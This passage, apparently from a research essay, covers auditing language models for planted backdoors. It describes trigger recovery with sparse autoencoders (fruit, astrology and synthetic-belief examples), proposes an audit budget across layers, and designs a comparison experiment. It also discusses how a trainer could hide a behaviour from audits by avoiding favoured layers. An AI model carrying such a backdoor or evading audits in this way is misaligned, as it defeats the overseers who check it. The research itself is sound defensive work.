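The researchers planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that made it answer "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever the prompt concerned fruit. The two best-matching features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". They also recovered a trigger that required both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, Hua planted a backdoor and Qin, who knew only its response, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. Qin used a more elaborate version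 of the method and had to try several layers.

The auditor also had some help locating the toy backdoors. Qin and colleagues trained only the second half of the model, so that an autoencoder made for an earlier layer of the original model would still fit. A real auditor wouldn't know which layers the trainer had left unchanged.

The methods failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers started from its warning about bananas but could not recover anything about peanuts. They had trained every layer of this model, which may have made the original autoencoders less suitable.

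They also tried an unmodified model, to rule out problems caused by the training. They took the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to the request "Name two moons" and looked for the concept of Mars at layers 8, 16 and 24 of 32. Only layer 16 had a feature related to Mars among its ten best matches, and the other nine were unrelated. The middle layer therefore did best in one of the few searches that researchers repeated at several depths. But this is a single example, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to choose that feature from the list.

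Knowing what to look for may transfer between models better than knowing where to look. *LLM Forensics* divides a backdoor into roles, such as detecting the trigger, and proposes that this division is its finding most likely to apply to other backdoors, even when the layers performing those roles differ.

### How an auditor could divide a budget

The plan proposed below is based on the evidence so far but is untested. Suppose an auditor has 200 hours to examine an 80-layer model and doesn't know what triggers the hidden behaviour. Suppose also that inspecting one layer closely, which includes training a sparse autoencoder and reading its most suspicious features, takes 15 hours.

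| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Prompting, with a second model writing varied prompts | 60 |
| Cheap tests at all 80 layers | 20 |
| Close inspection of four favoured layers | 60 |
| Close inspection of two layers chosen at random from the rest | 30 |
| Controls | 20 |
| Recording what the audit did not cover | 10 |

Prompting gets a large share because it worked best in AuditBench. It can also find a prompt that sets off the behaviour, which the internal search lacks. A single such prompt would let the auditor use activation patching.

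The auditor should run the quick tests on every layer because each extra layer adds little compute. They could train simple probes for the kinds of deception they suspect and average the scores over several depths. With access to the base model, they could also compare its weights and activations with those of the audited model. They should scan the weights in small groups of layers and keep each group's results separate, because noisy layers hid the trigger in some of Khilar's wider scans.

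For close inspection, the auditor could treat the model as 16 blocks of five neighbouring layers and read the middle layer of each chosen block. This assumes that neighbouring layers carry similar information. The four favoured blocks might be layers 36 to 55, where probes and interventions have often worked. If the low-compute tests point strongly to another block, the auditor could inspect that block instead of one of these four. The other two blocks should stay random, because a trainer can influence the low-compute tests. The auditor should draw them after receiving the model, so that nobody can plan around them.

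No study gives a reliable figure for how often a hidden behaviour is readable in the favoured blocks, so we assume 60%. We also assume that the behaviour is readable throughout exactly one block, and that close inspection of that block always finds it.

| Blocks inspected | Found if the 60% is right | Found if a trainer avoids the favoured blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 favoured and 2 others at random | 67% | 17% |
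| 6 of all 16 at random | 38% | 38% |
| 4 favoured only | 60% | 0% |

The figure in the first row is 0.6 + 0.4 × 2/12 = 67%. If the rule is right, the random reserve adds seven percentage points, which is not much for 30 hours of work. As in the earlier six-and-two split, the reserve is mainly a safeguard against a wrong rule or a trainer who knows the rule.

The controls would show whether a suspicious result comes from the particular site or just from its layer. To check suspicious attention heads, the auditor could remove random heads from the same layer for comparison, as Niyigaba and colleagues did. To check a suspicious feature, the auditor could amplify other features from the same layer by the same amount, and amplify the suspicious feature in a clean model.

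The final record should state which layers, components and kinds of prompt the auditor examined, and how likely each method was to find something. In this example, the auditor would have examined six layers closely and relied on an assumption about the 24 others in the same blocks. The auditor would have run only the quick tests on the remaining 50 layers.

The auditor should also record how much a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour. If there is a 40% chance that the behaviour is invisible without its trigger, as in the earlier 32-layer example, an auditor who initially put the probability at 50% should lower it only to about 38% after these close inspections find nothing.

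### The missing experiment

None of the audits above compares a location rule with its alternatives. To do so, researchers could run the same audit in three ways, with the same investigator and tools:

- with internal tools reading only the sites that the rule favours
- with the tools reading an equal number of sites chosen at random
- with the tools reading every site

Comparing the rule with random sites would show whether it contains useful information. Comparing it with every site would show what the rule misses, and whether a narrower search has benefits of its own. Searching every site could easily do worse than searching a few. Some AuditBench tools lowered the success rate by giving the agent false leads, and 80 layers of output would contain many more of them. Researchers should therefore run the every-site version twice, once with the same total budget as the others and once with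 enough time to read all the output.

The trial must use different behaviours from the ones researchers used to create the rule. With AuditBench, they could choose the favoured layers using seven behaviours and test that choice on the other seven. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of the models based on Qwen 3 14B, so researchers could test whether a rule based on relative depth also works for another model family.

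The trial should also vary how the models learned their behaviours. AuditBench and the experiments by Szablewski and colleagues both show that the training method can change which tools succeed. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that an investigating agent's success on models with demographic biases in medical reasoning varied with how well those models had kept their general quality. Adding clean models would make it possible to measure false alarms.

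If each model took part in only one version, such a trial would need about 95 models per version to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 40% one with 80% power. Using the same models in all three versions would reduce that number, and an AI investigator makes this practical because each run can start with no memory of earlier ones. AuditBench's 56 models might then be enough to detect a large effect, but they share only 14 behaviours, so they provide less evidence than 56 models with independent behaviours would.
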